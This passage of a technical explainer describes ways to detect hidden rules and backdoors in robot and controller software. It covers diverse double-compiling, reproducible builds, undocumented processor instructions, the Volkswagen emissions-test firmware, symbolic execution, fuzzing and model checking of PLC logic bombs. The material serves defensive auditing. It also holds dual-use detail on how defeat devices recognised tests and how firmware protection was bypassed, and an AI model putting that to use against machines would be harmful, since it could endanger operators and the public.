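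Reading the source therefore gives an operator less assurance than it seems to. The machine code still contains the added rule, so an analyst could find it there. But a compiler also produced the analyst's disassembler, and that compiler could have altered it to hide the rule.

David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The auditor has the source code of a suspect compiler, A, and wants to know whether A's machine code matches it. The method requires a second compiler, T, of independent origin.

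The method depends on the difference between the bytes of a compiler and the bytes it produces. Take the comparison with 12 from the stopping rule. Suppose that A's source code tells the compiler to put the value to be compared in register r0, which gives the bytes 0C 28. T prefers register r1, which gives 0C 29. The auditor proceeds in two stages:

```
stage 1   T  compiles A's source  ->  A1   (contains 0C 29, produces 0C 28)
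stage 2   A1 compiles A's source  ->  A2   (contains 0C 28, produces 0C 28)
compare   A2 with A, byte for byte
```

A1's bytes differ from A's because T translated it, and T generates code differently. But A1 follows the instructions in A's source code, so it translates programs as that source specifies. When it translates A's source code in stage 2, the output, A2, should be exactly what an untampered A produces from the same source. If A was built from that source by A itself, A2 and A are identical.

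Suppose that A carries Thompson's mechanism, which is missing from the source. T translates only what the source contains, so A1 and A2 both lack the mechanism and the comparison fails. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to put a compatible mechanism into T as well. T can be slow and have many unrelated faults, as long as it translates A's source correctly and does not carry the same mechanism.

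A comparison can fail even when there is no attack. When Wheeler tried the method on a small C compiler called tcc, the first differences came from ordinary faults in that compiler. He later applied it to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, using an Intel compiler as T. He also used it to expose a Thompson-style mechanism that someone had deliberately built into a Lisp compiler. A successful comparison means that A's machine code corresponds to A's source, but somebody still has to read that source and the source of the robot's own program.

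Both stages require that the same compiler always turns the same source into the same bytes. Many software projects don't meet this requirement, for trivial reasons. A compiler may store the time of day in the output file, or process source files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers who work on reproducible builds remove these causes so that anyone with the source code and the list of tools can produce an identical file. Volunteers have achieved this for more than 90% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

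Reproducible builds would help operators even if the source code stayed confidential. A testing laboratory could receive the source under a secrecy agreement, compile it, and publish a hash of the result. The operator would then remove the signature from the robot's firmware, hash it, and compare the two hashes. If an intruder had tampered with the build on the manufacturer's server, as happened at SolarWinds, the operator would discover it because the hashes would differ.

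But two builders who start from the same compromised files will produce the same compromised program. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux, after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. The downloadable release package contained a build script that was missing from the public source repository. The script extracted the backdoor from files that looked like test data and added it to the program, so anyone who rebuilt XZ Utils from the release package reproduced the backdoor. Builders who share a compiler with Thompson's mechanism would also all get the same compromised program, so diverse double-compiling is still necessary.

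Another approach reduces the amount of machine code that an auditor has to accept without source. GNU Guix is another Linux system, and in 2023 its developers showed how to build it from a 357-byte program, which is short enough for a person to read. That program compiles a slightly larger tool, which compiles a larger one, and so on up to the GCC compiler. The build still relied on an existing Linux kernel and some other tools.

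### Proof that a binary matches its source

An auditor can also try to prove that one particular translation is right, instead of repeating it. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel, which is the part of an operating system that separates programs from one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C do what a mathematical specification requires. The proof covered the C code and assumed that the compiler translated it correctly.

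Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein closed most of this gap in 2013. They turned both the kernel's C code and its machine code into logical formulas, using a detailed mathematical model of the Arm processor for the machine code. Automatic provers then checked, function by function, that the machine code does only what the C code allows. The compiler could still contain faults or tricks, but if one had affected this kernel's translated functions, the proof should have failed there.

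The proof assumed that the hand-written assembly code and the start-up code were correct and that the processor behaves like the model. It also covers only the kernel. Boeing flew an unmanned helicopter with seL4 on one of its computers in a programme of the American research agency DARPA, but the programs running on top of the kernel needed their own checks, such as model checking. The original proof also took considerable effort, running to about 200,000 lines for a program much smaller than the software of most robots.

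### Instructions that the processor's manual leaves out

All these methods assume that the processor carries out only published operations. If it also carries out unpublished ones, an operator may read the bytes correctly and still be wrong about what the machine does.

Researchers can search for undocumented instructions by running patterns of bits and checking whether the processor rejects them as invalid. If it accepts a pattern that the manual doesn't list, that pattern is an undocumented instruction. On processors whose instructions are all 32 bits long, a complete search at a million patterns a second takes about 72 minutes. But on the x86 processors in most personal computers, an instruction can be up to 15 bytes long, which gives about 1.3 × 10³⁶ patterns.

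In 2017, Christopher Domas shortened the x86 search with a program called sandsifter. It placed each candidate at the end of an accessible area of memory, so that an error showed when the processor tried to read another byte. From this he could work out how long each instruction was and which bytes mattered, which reduced the search to about 100 million candidates, or roughly a day. He found undocumented instructions in processors from Intel, AMD and VIA, and one instruction that froze a processor completely. He also found bytes that common disassemblers decoded with the wrong length. When this happens, the auditor reads a different program from the one the processor runs, even though the file is genuine and its hash is correct.

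A year later, Domas showed that some VIA C3 processors had a second set of instructions that could give an ordinary program full control of the computer. VIA had marketed these processors for industrial equipment, among other uses. Its data sheet mentioned an alternative instruction set but did not describe it. Domas called the feature a backdoor, while others considered it a poorly documented test function.

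*SoK: ARCUS* (2026), a survey of automated hardware testing, lists several later search tools, including UISFuzz (2019), iScanU (2020), which scans processors with simpler instruction sets, and RISCVuzz. Researchers at the German centre CISPA used RISCVuzz to run the same instructions on several chips of the open RISC-V design and look for differences. In 2024 they reported that certain instructions on one chip, the XuanTie C910 from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, wrote directly to physical memory and bypassed the protection between programs. No software update can repair the circuits, so the remedy is to switch off a whole group of the chip's instructions.

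In another work covered by that survey, Muhui Jiang and colleagues (2021) looked for Arm instructions that behave differently on real chips than in emulators, which are programs that imitate a processor. Analysts often run a robot's firmware in an emulator because this is safer and makes the firmware easier to observe. Where the emulator and the chip differ, a test in the emulator is weak evidence of how the robot will behave.

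In March 2025, Google researchers published details of a flaw in AMD's Zen processors that lets an attacker change what a program does without changing the program's bytes. Microcode, an internal layer of the chip, defines how it carries out some instructions, and the chip is supposed to accept only microcode changes signed by AMD. But AMD's signature check used an unsuitable function instead of a proper hash, with a key taken from a public example, so the researchers could make changes that the chip accepted as genuine. They demonstrated this by making the instruction for random numbers return 4 every time. An attacker would first need administrator control of the computer, and AMD has issued updates.

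In the same month, the Spanish company Tarlogic reported 29 undocumented commands in the ESP32, an inexpensive wireless chip from Espressif used in many connected devices. The commands let software on the device access the chip's memory. Tarlogic first called them a backdoor, then a "hidden feature". Espressif replied that they were debugging commands that nobody could trigger over the air, and promised an update to remove access to them.

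None of these discoveries was a rule that changed how a robot moves. But they suggest that an audit should include an instruction search when a failure could kill people, and that most other operators should spend their time on the layers above the processor. A search can also miss an instruction that the processor accepts only after a particular sequence of events or in a special debugging state, because a scan in the normal state will record it as invalid. The tester then has too many possible conditions to try, as does someone who looks for a hidden trigger by running the robot.

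### What European law will require a machine to report

An operator must know which software is installed on the machine before comparing versions or hashes. The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will make this easier for safety software. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and to be able to provide this information at all times in an easily accessible form. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration.

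Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale or into service. The log must cover five years after each upload. It may serve only to show that the machine complies with the annex, on a reasoned request from a national authority, so the section gives the operator no right to see it.

These duties fall well short of verification. Section 1.1.9 requires neither a hash nor access to the code, and a name with a version number would seem to satisfy its wording. The machine's own software displays that number, so a modified program could still display the old one. The duty to identify software covers only what the machine needs to operate safely, which may exclude a service that sends status reports. The rules on corruption also treat the manufacturer's version as correct, and the section on control systems refers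 to malicious attempts by "third parties".

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The first printed text gave 14 January, but the EU corrected it within days, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), the machine tool makers' association and others asked the EU to delay the cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027 to align them with the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. Manufacturers put the cost of compliance at more than one million euros for each platform architecture, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that companies that had done nothing since the rules were announced would not act if given more time.

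The minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that in April the European Commission foresaw no delay. They also give October 2026 as the target for publishing EN 50742, the standard meant to show manufacturers how to meet these requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation in July, but the changes that IBF Solutions lists concern artificial intelligence and do not alter section 1.1.9 or the starting date.

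The new duties cover machines that come onto the market from that date, as *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas, also notes. A robot already working in a factory does not need a software display added in January. Its operator can still ask the manufacturer for a list of installed software versions with their SHA-256 hashes, and make such a list a condition of the next purchase.

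## How is a hidden condition found when there is no source code?

An analyst who has only machine code starts where sensor values enter the program and where commands leave it, and works towards the decisions in between. The best-documented example comes from the engine controllers behind the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. Like a robot's control computer, an engine controller repeatedly reads sensors, calculates and sends commands, in this case to valves and fuel injectors. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team, without source code, found hundreds of versions of the controllers' firmware that contained a rule for recognising emissions tests.

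### From a sealed controller to readable code

The analyst first needs a firmware image, a complete copy of the stored software. Contag and colleagues took many images from a Volkswagen website for repair shops and others from enthusiasts who modify their cars' software. Where nobody offers the file, the analyst has to copy it from the chip. *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015) explains how Felix Domke, one of the co-authors, had already done this for his own car, a Volkswagen Sharan. He had to open the controller, so he bought a very similar one on eBay for about 150 euros instead of using the one in his car. The program was password-protected, and he got past this protection through a flaw in the chip. The same method failed on another controller with a slightly different chip, so an operator may be unable to copy the program even from a machine they own.

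Next, the analyst has to know which processor the bytes are for, because the bytes themselves may look valid on several. The stopping rule for the robot arm was 0C 28 01 D1 00 F0 7C F8 on a small Arm processor. If the analyst sets the disassembler to x86 processors instead, it produces this:

```
0C 28    or   al, 0x28
01 D1    add  ecx, edx
00 F0    add  al, dh
7C F8    jl   0x000
```

All four instructions are valid, and together they form a small loop unrelated to stopping an arm. But decoding a whole file with the wrong instruction set yields few complete functions. A 2026 study of firmware emulation, titled *SoK* like the survey of humanoid robots, used this to filter unknown files. Its researchers ran the decompiler Ghidra on each file with several common instruction sets and discarded the file if Ghidra found fewer than ten valid functions. From two collections totaling 25,654 files,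 they ended up with 4,571 different programs for Arm's Cortex-M family of small processors.

Disassembly leaves the analyst with thousands of unnamed functions, so the next task is to find one whose purpose is certain. The firmware Domke studied contained no readable text to search for, so he began with the messages that the controller exchanges with the rest of the car. He knew the format of some, including the one that carries the steering wheel angle, so he could find where the firmware stored the angle and then every function that used it. A2L files, which list the names, addresses and units of a controller's variables, were even more helpful. Carmakers use them to adjust settings, and car enthusiasts trade them online. Someone auditing a robot could start the same way, from a joint angle on its internal network or an error code on its display.

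### Tracing data from sensors to actuators

Data-flow tracing follows a value through a program from where it enters to where it has an effect. The stopping rule might look like this after decompilation, with names added for readability:

```c
raw   = read_sensor(3);
force = raw / 4;
limit = table[7];
if (force == limit)
    stop_arm();
```

A tracing tool marks `raw` because it comes from a sensor. It then marks `force`, which the program calculates from `raw`, and reports that the comparison depends on a sensor. An analyst can also work backwards from `stop_arm`. The call depends on `force` and `limit`, and `limit` comes from a stored table, so the analyst has to read that table as well as the code. If a trace from a motor command leads back to the date or the robot's serial number, and the motor's job requires neither, the branch is worth examining more closely.

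Tools can trace data this way on a large scale. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025), which presents an AI system for the same kind of work, names Mango as one such tool for firmware services. Bosch, which makes engine controllers, appears to design their software as diagrams and generate the code from them. According to Domke, the generated code has hardly any branches. It calculates every variant in every cycle and then selects one result, which keeps the running time constant. Robot firmware may work the same way. An analyst who looks only for conditional jumps will miss a rule that works through such a selection, so the trace has to include whatever controls the selection.

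Domke also checked his reading of the code against the running car. He logged the controller's variables about 50 times a second while the car followed the official European driving cycle on rollers. The controller injected AdBlue, a fluid that reduces nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, until the car left the cycle, then stopped at once. Domke cautioned that the firmware had a second way of calculating the dose, which could still inject AdBlue on the road, and that he did not know how much less the controller injected overall.

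### How the firmware recognised an emissions test

In an official test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published speed profile. The American city test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Because the speeds are fixed, the car has covered almost the same distance by any given moment in every test.

Volkswagen's firmware stored the result of its check in a variable for what Bosch's documentation calls the "acoustic condition", where 1 meant test mode and 0 meant normal driving. In the version that Contag and colleagues examined most closely, the firmware set the variable to 1 when the engine started if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 °C and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, as it is up to about 2,000 metres above sea level. Nearly every start met these conditions, so the car began in test mode and left it only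 when something ruled out a test. Starting in test mode is safer for a manufacturer that wants to pass, because wrongly staying in it only makes the car run more cleanly for longer.

From 2007, the firmware could rule out a test by comparing time with distance. For each test pattern, it stored two curves, one for the shortest and one for the longest distance the car should have covered by a given time. In simplified form, the check for one pattern is:

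```c
low  = curve(table_A, t);
high = curve(table_B, t);
if (d < low || d > high)
    left_pattern_1 = 1;
```

Here t is the time since the car first exceeded a set speed, and d is the distance. To use invented figures, if `table_A` gives 4 kilometres at 600 seconds and 5 kilometres at 700, `curve` returns 4.5 for 650 seconds. Once the car has left a pattern, the flag stays set. A version from 2009 had seven patterns, and when all seven flags were set, the car switched to normal driving. It then used different values for fuel injection and exhaust gas recirculation, among other things. In some cases, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

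Four versions from December 2014 had ten patterns. Three of the patterns had an additional check, which ruled out a test if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for a second. A driver testing a car on rollers does not need to steer. One of these three patterns had curves so far apart that ten official test cycles fitted between them, and an ordinary journey could have fitted too. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions when these versions came out.

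Nothing in the simplified code identifies an emissions test. `curve` is a general function that the firmware uses throughout, and the test patterns are only numbers in tables. This follows from how the companies divided the work. Contag and colleagues found that Bosch had documented all the code they analysed, and found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of it. The carmakers adjusted stored constants to suit each model. The distance check in the code has a name that suggests engine noise, and its purpose becomes clear only when someone plots the curves next to the official tests, which some of the curves follow closely. A rule like this detects the test itself, as Cockerill's narrow definition of a defeat device requires.

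Much of this account relies on Bosch documents that car enthusiasts had passed around. Contag and colleagues could not be certain that the documents were authentic, but they checked the main parts, including the acoustic condition, against the machine code and found that these matched.

They also examined a Fiat 500X, which uses the same family of Bosch controllers. Two parallel sets of rules, rather than curves, decided when to clean the catalyst that stores nitrogen oxides. The documentation calls one set "homologation", meaning official approval, and the other "real driving". The homologation rules could start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started and before the car had used 1.3 litres of fuel. After that, the car cleaned the catalyst less often, which saved fuel but increased emissions. The European test at the time took just under 20 minutes, so it ended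 before the time limit. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. In the machine code, the time limit is an ordinary comparison between a timer and a stored number, but the labels in the documentation make it look suspicious.

### How CurveDiff searched 963 firmware images

Once Contag and colleagues understood the Volkswagen rule, they wrote a tool called CurveDiff to find it automatically. It works in four steps:

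1. It disassembles the image and finds the general `curve` function by recognising the calculation that function performs.
2. It rewrites each function of the firmware so that every variable receives a value only once. This makes it simple to trace where a value came from.
3. It looks for pairs of calls to `curve` that use the same time value but different tables, and whose results meet in a check of whether a number lies between them.
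4. It extracts the two tables and compares them with official test cycles. The cycles list speeds, so the tool first adds these up to get distances. It reports a match if the test stays between the two curves, ignoring the last 10 per cent because some checks end a little early.

The tool does not need the names of any variables, so it also works on images for which nobody has an A2L file.

Contag and colleagues ran the tool on 963 images. It analysed 924; another 20 exceeded the seven-minute limit and 19 failed during disassembly. It found the rule in 406 images, or 44 per cent of those analysed, and 333 of these had at least one active test pattern. (The paper's introduction gives 926 analysed, but only 924 fits the other figures.) The analysis took less than two minutes per image on average.

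The other 73 images contained the code, but the carmaker had switched the rule off by filling their tables with values that no drive could satisfy. An auditor who read only the code could not have told these images from the active ones. In at least 268 of the 406 images, the acoustic condition could affect exhaust gas recirculation, and the stored values made it do so in 247 of those.

These counts do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the remaining 518 images contained some other hidden rule. CurveDiff would not have found Fiat's timer, and it can miss a check that is spread over several functions. Contag and colleagues confirmed some of its findings by hand but did not report a false-alarm rate. They also wrote the tool for a rule they already understood, so an operator who does not know what to look for needs more general methods.

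### Comparing two versions of a program

An operator who has two versions of a program can compare them to find what is new. Comparing them byte by byte shows far too many differences, because adding a few instructions moves everything after them. Suppose an update moves the routine that stops the arm from address 0x100 to 0x140. The call to it changes from 00 F0 7C F8 to 00 F0 9C F8, although the rule is the same. The analyst therefore searches for the surrounding bytes and ignores those that contain addresses. Any code left unmatched is new or altered. If the new version also checks the date before calling the routine, that check will be among the few lines left to read.

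Domke's A2L file was for a different software version from the one in his car, so he used this kind of matching to transfer the names. Where he could not find an identical function, he looked at the order of the variables and at the code that used them. Critics said the version mismatch invalidated his findings. He replied that he had checked each match against the rest of the program.

The Bosch documents show how much comparing versions could have revealed. The documents from 2005 and 2006 contain the acoustic condition without any test curves. Five pairs of curves appear in May 2007, and seven in early 2009. Over the same period, the condition spread from one or two parts of the firmware to nine or ten. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) applies version comparison earlier, to catch backdoors when developers submit a change or publish a release. The method can't reveal a rule that was in the first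 version, and it becomes much less useful if the manufacturer changes compilers, since that can alter nearly every function.

### Solving for the value that triggers a rule

Symbolic execution treats the inputs of a program as unknowns and works out which values lead to a particular branch. Take this version of the stopping rule:

```c
x = 3 * reading + 5;
if (x == 41)
    stop_arm();
```

The tool replaces the reading with an unknown, r. After the first line, x equals 3r + 5, so the arm stops only if 3r + 5 = 41. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such conditions, returns r = 12. A search of the code for the number 12 would find nothing. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) demonstrates this on control logic, where a pattern search found a plain comparison with 12 but missed four disguised forms that a solver-based tool caught.

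Minesweeper, from 2008, was one of the first tools to find triggers this way. It used a solver to find inputs that would reach each hidden branch, then ran the program with those inputs so an analyst could see what happened. Samhi and Bartel (2021) report in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* that it took less than 30 minutes for each of four real programs and left fewer than 14 candidates to check in each. A later tool, Firmalice, applied symbolic execution to firmware. The analyst specifies an operation that should require a login, and the tool searches for inputs that reach it without a proper one. *Hunting the Ghost* (2025) uses angr, a toolkit from the research group behind Firmalice, to search for hidden services in the firmware of connected devices.

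The main obstacle is the number of paths. Every independent branch can double it, so 10 branches give 1,024 paths, 30 give more than a billion, and 100 give about 10³⁰. A controller repeats its program, so 10 branches per cycle give more than a billion paths after three cycles. The analysis may therefore fail to find a rule that waits for a long sequence of events. Samhi and Bartel found that analysis time for Android apps grew roughly exponentially with the number of branches. With a limit of one hour per app, their tool crashed or ran out of time on a fifth of them. Firmalice reduces the problem by examining only the code that can influence the chosen operation. An analyst could do the same for a robot by starting from one motor command.

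Solvers also fail when the trigger depends on cryptography. The backdoor in XZ Utils responded only to input signed with its author's private key, which nobody can calculate from the program. An analyst could still find the signature check in the code and ask why a compression program needed one.

### Steering test inputs towards the trigger

An operator who can run the software outside the robot can also use a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically. A tester who learns nothing from a wrong guess may have to try all 4,294,967,296 possible triggers calculated earlier. A modern fuzzer, however, records which path each input takes through the code, and it can split a comparison of four bytes into four comparisons of one byte. A correct first byte then produces a new path, so the fuzzer keeps that byte while it tries the next. In the ideal case, it needs at most 4 × 256 =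 1,024 attempts.

The fuzzer also has to detect when a hidden rule has acted, since a well-written rule doesn't crash the program. *ROSA* presents a tool that does this by comparing similar runs. The tool spends a minute collecting typical inputs. For each later input, it finds the typical one that took the most similar path through the program, then compares the requests the program made to the operating system in each run. For example, wrong passwords should all lead to an error message. If one of them starts a command instead, the tool reports it.

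Its developers tested it on 17 backdoors, seven of them real, including four from the software of commercial routers. The tool found every backdoor at least once and succeeded in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs, after an hour and a half on average. In the other 24 runs, the fuzzer never triggered the backdoor. The tool left about seven reports per program for a person to check, at roughly two minutes each. Stringer, an older tool that looks for suspicious fixed text in the code, found only four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 pieces of text to check.

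These are good results, but all the programs ran on Linux on x86 processors. For a robot arm, a tool would have to compare motor commands and would need an emulator that imitates the arm's sensors and clock.

### Searching for suspicious triggers

Some tools search for any condition that looks like a trigger, without knowing what the payload is. Most of the research concerns Android apps, where researchers call a harmful rule of this kind a logic bomb. In *TriggerScope*, Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues describe a navigation app for soldiers that requests a long route instead of the shortest one after a fixed date. The app is supposed to use locations and the network, so neither looks unusual. Their tool instead looks for a sensitive operation controlled by a narrow condition, such as a comparison of the date, the location or a text message with a fixed value.

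Fratantonio and colleagues reported that their tool, TriggerScope, detected all 14 malicious apps in their test set and raised false alarms on only 0.38 per cent of 9,582 harmless apps. It also found two unknown backdoors in apps they had assumed were harmless.

Samhi and Bartel could not reproduce the low false-alarm rate. The original tool was not public, so they rebuilt it from its description and ran it on 508,122 apps. Their version raised false alarms on at least 17 per cent of the apps it could analyse. At that rate, a search of 1,000 harmless programs would flag about 170, compared with about four at the rate first reported. Removing more than 90 per cent of the operations that the tool treats as sensitive cut the rate to around 0.3 per cent, but the tool then missed 70 to 95 per cent of malicious apps. The comparison is not exact, because the original list of harmless apps had been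 lost and a malicious app does not necessarily contain a hidden trigger. Still, the gap is so large that an operator should not rely on the original figure.

The rebuilt tool was more useful as a guide for a human reader. When Samhi and Bartel went through 200 apps by hand, they used its reports to find the malicious code in less than two minutes on average.

Alecci, Samhi and colleagues describe a newer tool, Difuzer++, in *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context-Aware Anomaly Detection*. It sorts apps into groups with similar functions and looks for conditions that are unusual within the group. A navigation app may check the user's location, but a calculator has no obvious reason to. In their tests, 98.56 per cent of the operations that the tool flagged were suspicious by their definition, and 58.8 per cent of the suspicious ones were real logic bombs, compared with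 29.7 per cent without the grouping. The same idea might work for robots, since a satellite position is normal input for a delivery robot but strange for a welding arm. A tool would first need the firmware of many similar robots to establish what is normal, and such collections are much harder to obtain than Android apps.

### Legitimate rules that look the same

Even at the best of these rates, four in ten suspicious conditions are not logic bombs. Better tools may reduce that number, but part of the problem is that harmless programs use similar conditions. Samhi and Bartel's tool flagged one harmless app that compared the date with a 15-day limit to see whether a free trial had ended. It flagged another that used a library that tried to open the camera until a set time had passed. *TriggerZoo* (2022), a collection of test apps for such tools, includes 166 apps with harmless triggers as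 well as 240 with logic bombs, because the two are so hard to tell apart.

Robots have many legitimate rules of this kind. A service reminder depends on a date, a delivery robot slows down in certain places, and an arm stops at a certain force. Even a false reading on a display can be legitimate. Domke found that his car's engine controller smoothed out small changes in engine speed before sending the value to the dashboard, so the needle stayed still when the engine speed varied slightly. The speedometer is designed to show a higher speed than the real one, partly for regulatory reasons. In the code, both adjustments look much like a payload that falsifies sensor readings.

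## Can software prove that a control program contains no hidden condition?

Software can prove that no sequence of inputs, however long, makes a control program break a written rule. This rules out any hidden instruction that would break that rule, but not others. The technique, called model checking, automatically examines every state the program can reach. Symbolic execution soon runs out of time on a controller because the number of paths multiplies with every cycle. Model checking can sometimes avoid this problem by proving something about a few consecutive cycles that then holds for all cycles.

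### From a repeated cycle to a formula

A PLC holds its sensor readings fixed while it runs its program once, and sets its outputs only at the end of the cycle. A cycle typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *ESBMC-PLC+*). Because the inputs cannot change partway through, one pass of the program behaves like a mathematical function. It takes the sensor readings and the values saved from the last cycle, and returns the outputs and the values to save for the next cycle.

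Call all the values that the program keeps, including its outputs, its state s. Three formulas then describe the problem:

- I(s) is true if the controller can start in state s.
- T(s, s′) is true if one cycle can lead from s to s′ for some combination of sensor readings.
- P(s) is true if s has the property that the operator wants to prove.

The verifier lets every sensor take any value in every cycle, so it covers the reading of 12 that stops the robot arm even if nobody guesses that value. It also covers all pairs of 32-bit values, far more than a tester could try.

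P has to be a safety property, which means a statement that something bad never happens. "These two actuators are never on together" is a typical one, and in symbols it is ¬(A ∧ B). For the stopping rule, an operator might write:

```
stop ⇒ (button ∨ force > 50)
```

From the manual, without seeing any code, an operator can write the property "the arm may stop only if someone has pressed the emergency button or the force exceeds 50 newtons." A stop at exactly 12 newtons with the button unpressed violates this property. The operator must list every legitimate reason for stopping, because the verifier will also report stops for any omitted reason as violations.

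Some payloads prevent an action, such as a motor starting. The property then needs a deadline, such as "the motor runs within five cycles of the start signal". Dantas and colleagues' tool, also called ESBMC-PLC+, accepts such deadlines but cannot check a property that requires only that the motor start "eventually".

### Bounded model checking and k-induction

Bounded model checking writes out the cycle a fixed number of times and asks a solver whether the property can fail along the way. For a run of k states, the question is whether any values make this formula true:

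```
I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂,sₖ₋₁) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ₋₁))
```

If the solver finds such values, they form a counterexample, which lists the inputs that lead to the failure, cycle by cycle. If it finds none, the property holds for those k states, but it could still fail in the next one. If each cycle takes 10 milliseconds, 100 states cover about one second of operation.

To cover all later cycles, the verifier can use k-induction. In the form that Gadelha, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond k-induction*, describe for an earlier version of the same verifier, it has two main parts:

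```
base case
  I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂,sₖ₋₁)
      ⇒  P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁)

inductive step, for every n
  P(sₙ) ∧ … ∧ P(sₙ₊ₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₙ,sₙ₊₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₙ₊ₖ₋₁,sₙ₊ₖ)
      ⇒  P(sₙ₊ₖ)
```

The base case uses the same bounded check to show that the first k states are good. The inductive step shows that k good states in a row always lead to another good one. Together they prove that the property holds however long the machine runs. If the inductive step fails, the tool raises k by one and tries again, up to a limit.

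Here is a small program in which n counts the stages of a job. It starts at 0 and cannot be negative.

```c
if (n >= 10) n = 0;
else         n = n + 2;
A = (n == 4) || (n == 7);
B = (n == 8) || (n == 7);
```

Both actuators would come on at stage 7, but n only takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so that never happens. With k = 1, the inductive step still fails, because it starts from any state that has the property, including n = 5, and 5 leads to 7. With k = 2 the solver finds the sequence 3, 5, 7, and with k = 3 it finds 1, 3, 5, 7. With k = 4 a counterexample would need a value that leads to 1, and none exists, so the proof succeeds.

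Now suppose the starting value in the configuration data is 1. The code is the same, but the base case finds the route 1, 3, 5, 7 and reports it. An auditor's proof has to include the stored values the machine actually uses.

The failures at k = 1, 2 and 3 came from states that the program can never reach. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) identifies this as the usual reason induction fails on software. If n could be negative, the chain would continue back through −1 and −3 for more than a billion steps, and the tool would return "unknown" even though the program is safe. The remedy is to add an invariant, a fact that is true in every reachable state. Here the invariant "n is even" rules out 5, so the proof succeeds with k = 1.

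A program can also contain a hidden rule when the result is "unknown". The base case finds a violation only when k is at least the length of the shortest route to it. A hidden counter that waits ten days, at 10 milliseconds a cycle, needs 86.4 million cycles. Gadelha and colleagues also search backwards from the violation, which halves the number of steps but still leaves 43.2 million. The inductive step can't prove a false property, so the tool should not call such a program safe, but the tool will probably never find the trigger. An operator should treat "unknown" as a reason to look at the code.

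The method is fast on small programs. Dantas and colleagues compared ESBMC-PLC+ with nuXmv, an established model checker. For programs with two timers, each with 32,768 possible values, nuXmv's two methods took between 85 and 107 seconds, and ESBMC-PLC+ took less than 0.2 seconds. With eight timers, which have about 10³⁶ combinations of values, both nuXmv methods reached the two-minute limit without finishing, while ESBMC-PLC+ still took less than 0.2 seconds. But the largest of these programs had 21 rungs, and a robot's software is far larger.

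### A second rule inside a comparison block

In July 2026, the same three researchers published *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+*, in which they used their verifier to look for hidden rules. Govil and colleagues introduced the term "ladder logic bomb" for a hidden conditional instruction in control logic.

Their main example is a function block, a reusable component that appears in a ladder diagram as a box with inputs and outputs. This one compares two numbers and outputs whether they are equal. The tampered version has a second rule, written here in C:

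```c
out = (in1 == in2);
if (in1 == 12)
    while (1) { }
```

When the first input is 12, the program enters an endless loop, so the controller never sets its outputs. A real PLC has a watchdog, a timer that aborts any cycle that takes too long, but the program still stops controlling the machine.

Earlier verifiers for ladder diagrams could not find this rule. They translated the rungs and recorded that the program used a comparison block, but left out what was inside the block. The clean and tampered programs therefore became practically the same model, and no property check could distinguish them.

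An earlier tool by the same group had failed in this way on a harmless traffic-light program. The tool ignored the program's timers, so the orange light never came on in its model. Every property about the lights held, and the tool reported "safe" without checking anything that mattered. Dantas and colleagues call this vacuous verification.

Their new method, ESBMC-LLB, adds about 240 lines of code and a small translator in front of the verifier. It translates the inside of each block and gives every loop a counter with a limit, as a watchdog would:

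```c
out = (in1 == in2);
if (in1 == 12)
    for (w = 0; ; w++)
        assert(w < LIMIT);
```

The endless loop is now an ordinary safety violation. The assertion fails if the loop runs `LIMIT` times, and the program reaches the loop only if `in1` is 12. The solver searches for inputs that break the assertion and returns `in1 = 12`, which is the trigger. The clean block has no such loop, and k-induction proves it safe for all cycles.

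Many payloads contain no loop, so the researchers added a second check that connects each block's outputs to the rest of the program. They tried it on a block that controls two actuators that must never be on together. In the tampered version, setting one input to 77 turned both on. The verifier reported the violation and identified 77 as the value that triggered it. It also proved the clean version safe.

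The verifier also found the disguised comparisons that a pattern search missed, and sometimes found extra values that satisfied them unintentionally. One variant tests whether (x − 12)² is zero. In ordinary arithmetic, only 12 satisfies this. In a 32-bit variable, 65,548 does too, because subtracting 12 gives 65,536, whose square is 2³², and the processor keeps only the last 32 bits, which are all zero. The effect is real, but the study's own example of it, 1,073,840,131, can't be right, because its square is supposed to end up as 144 and the square of an odd number is odd.

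### How many planted rules the tools found

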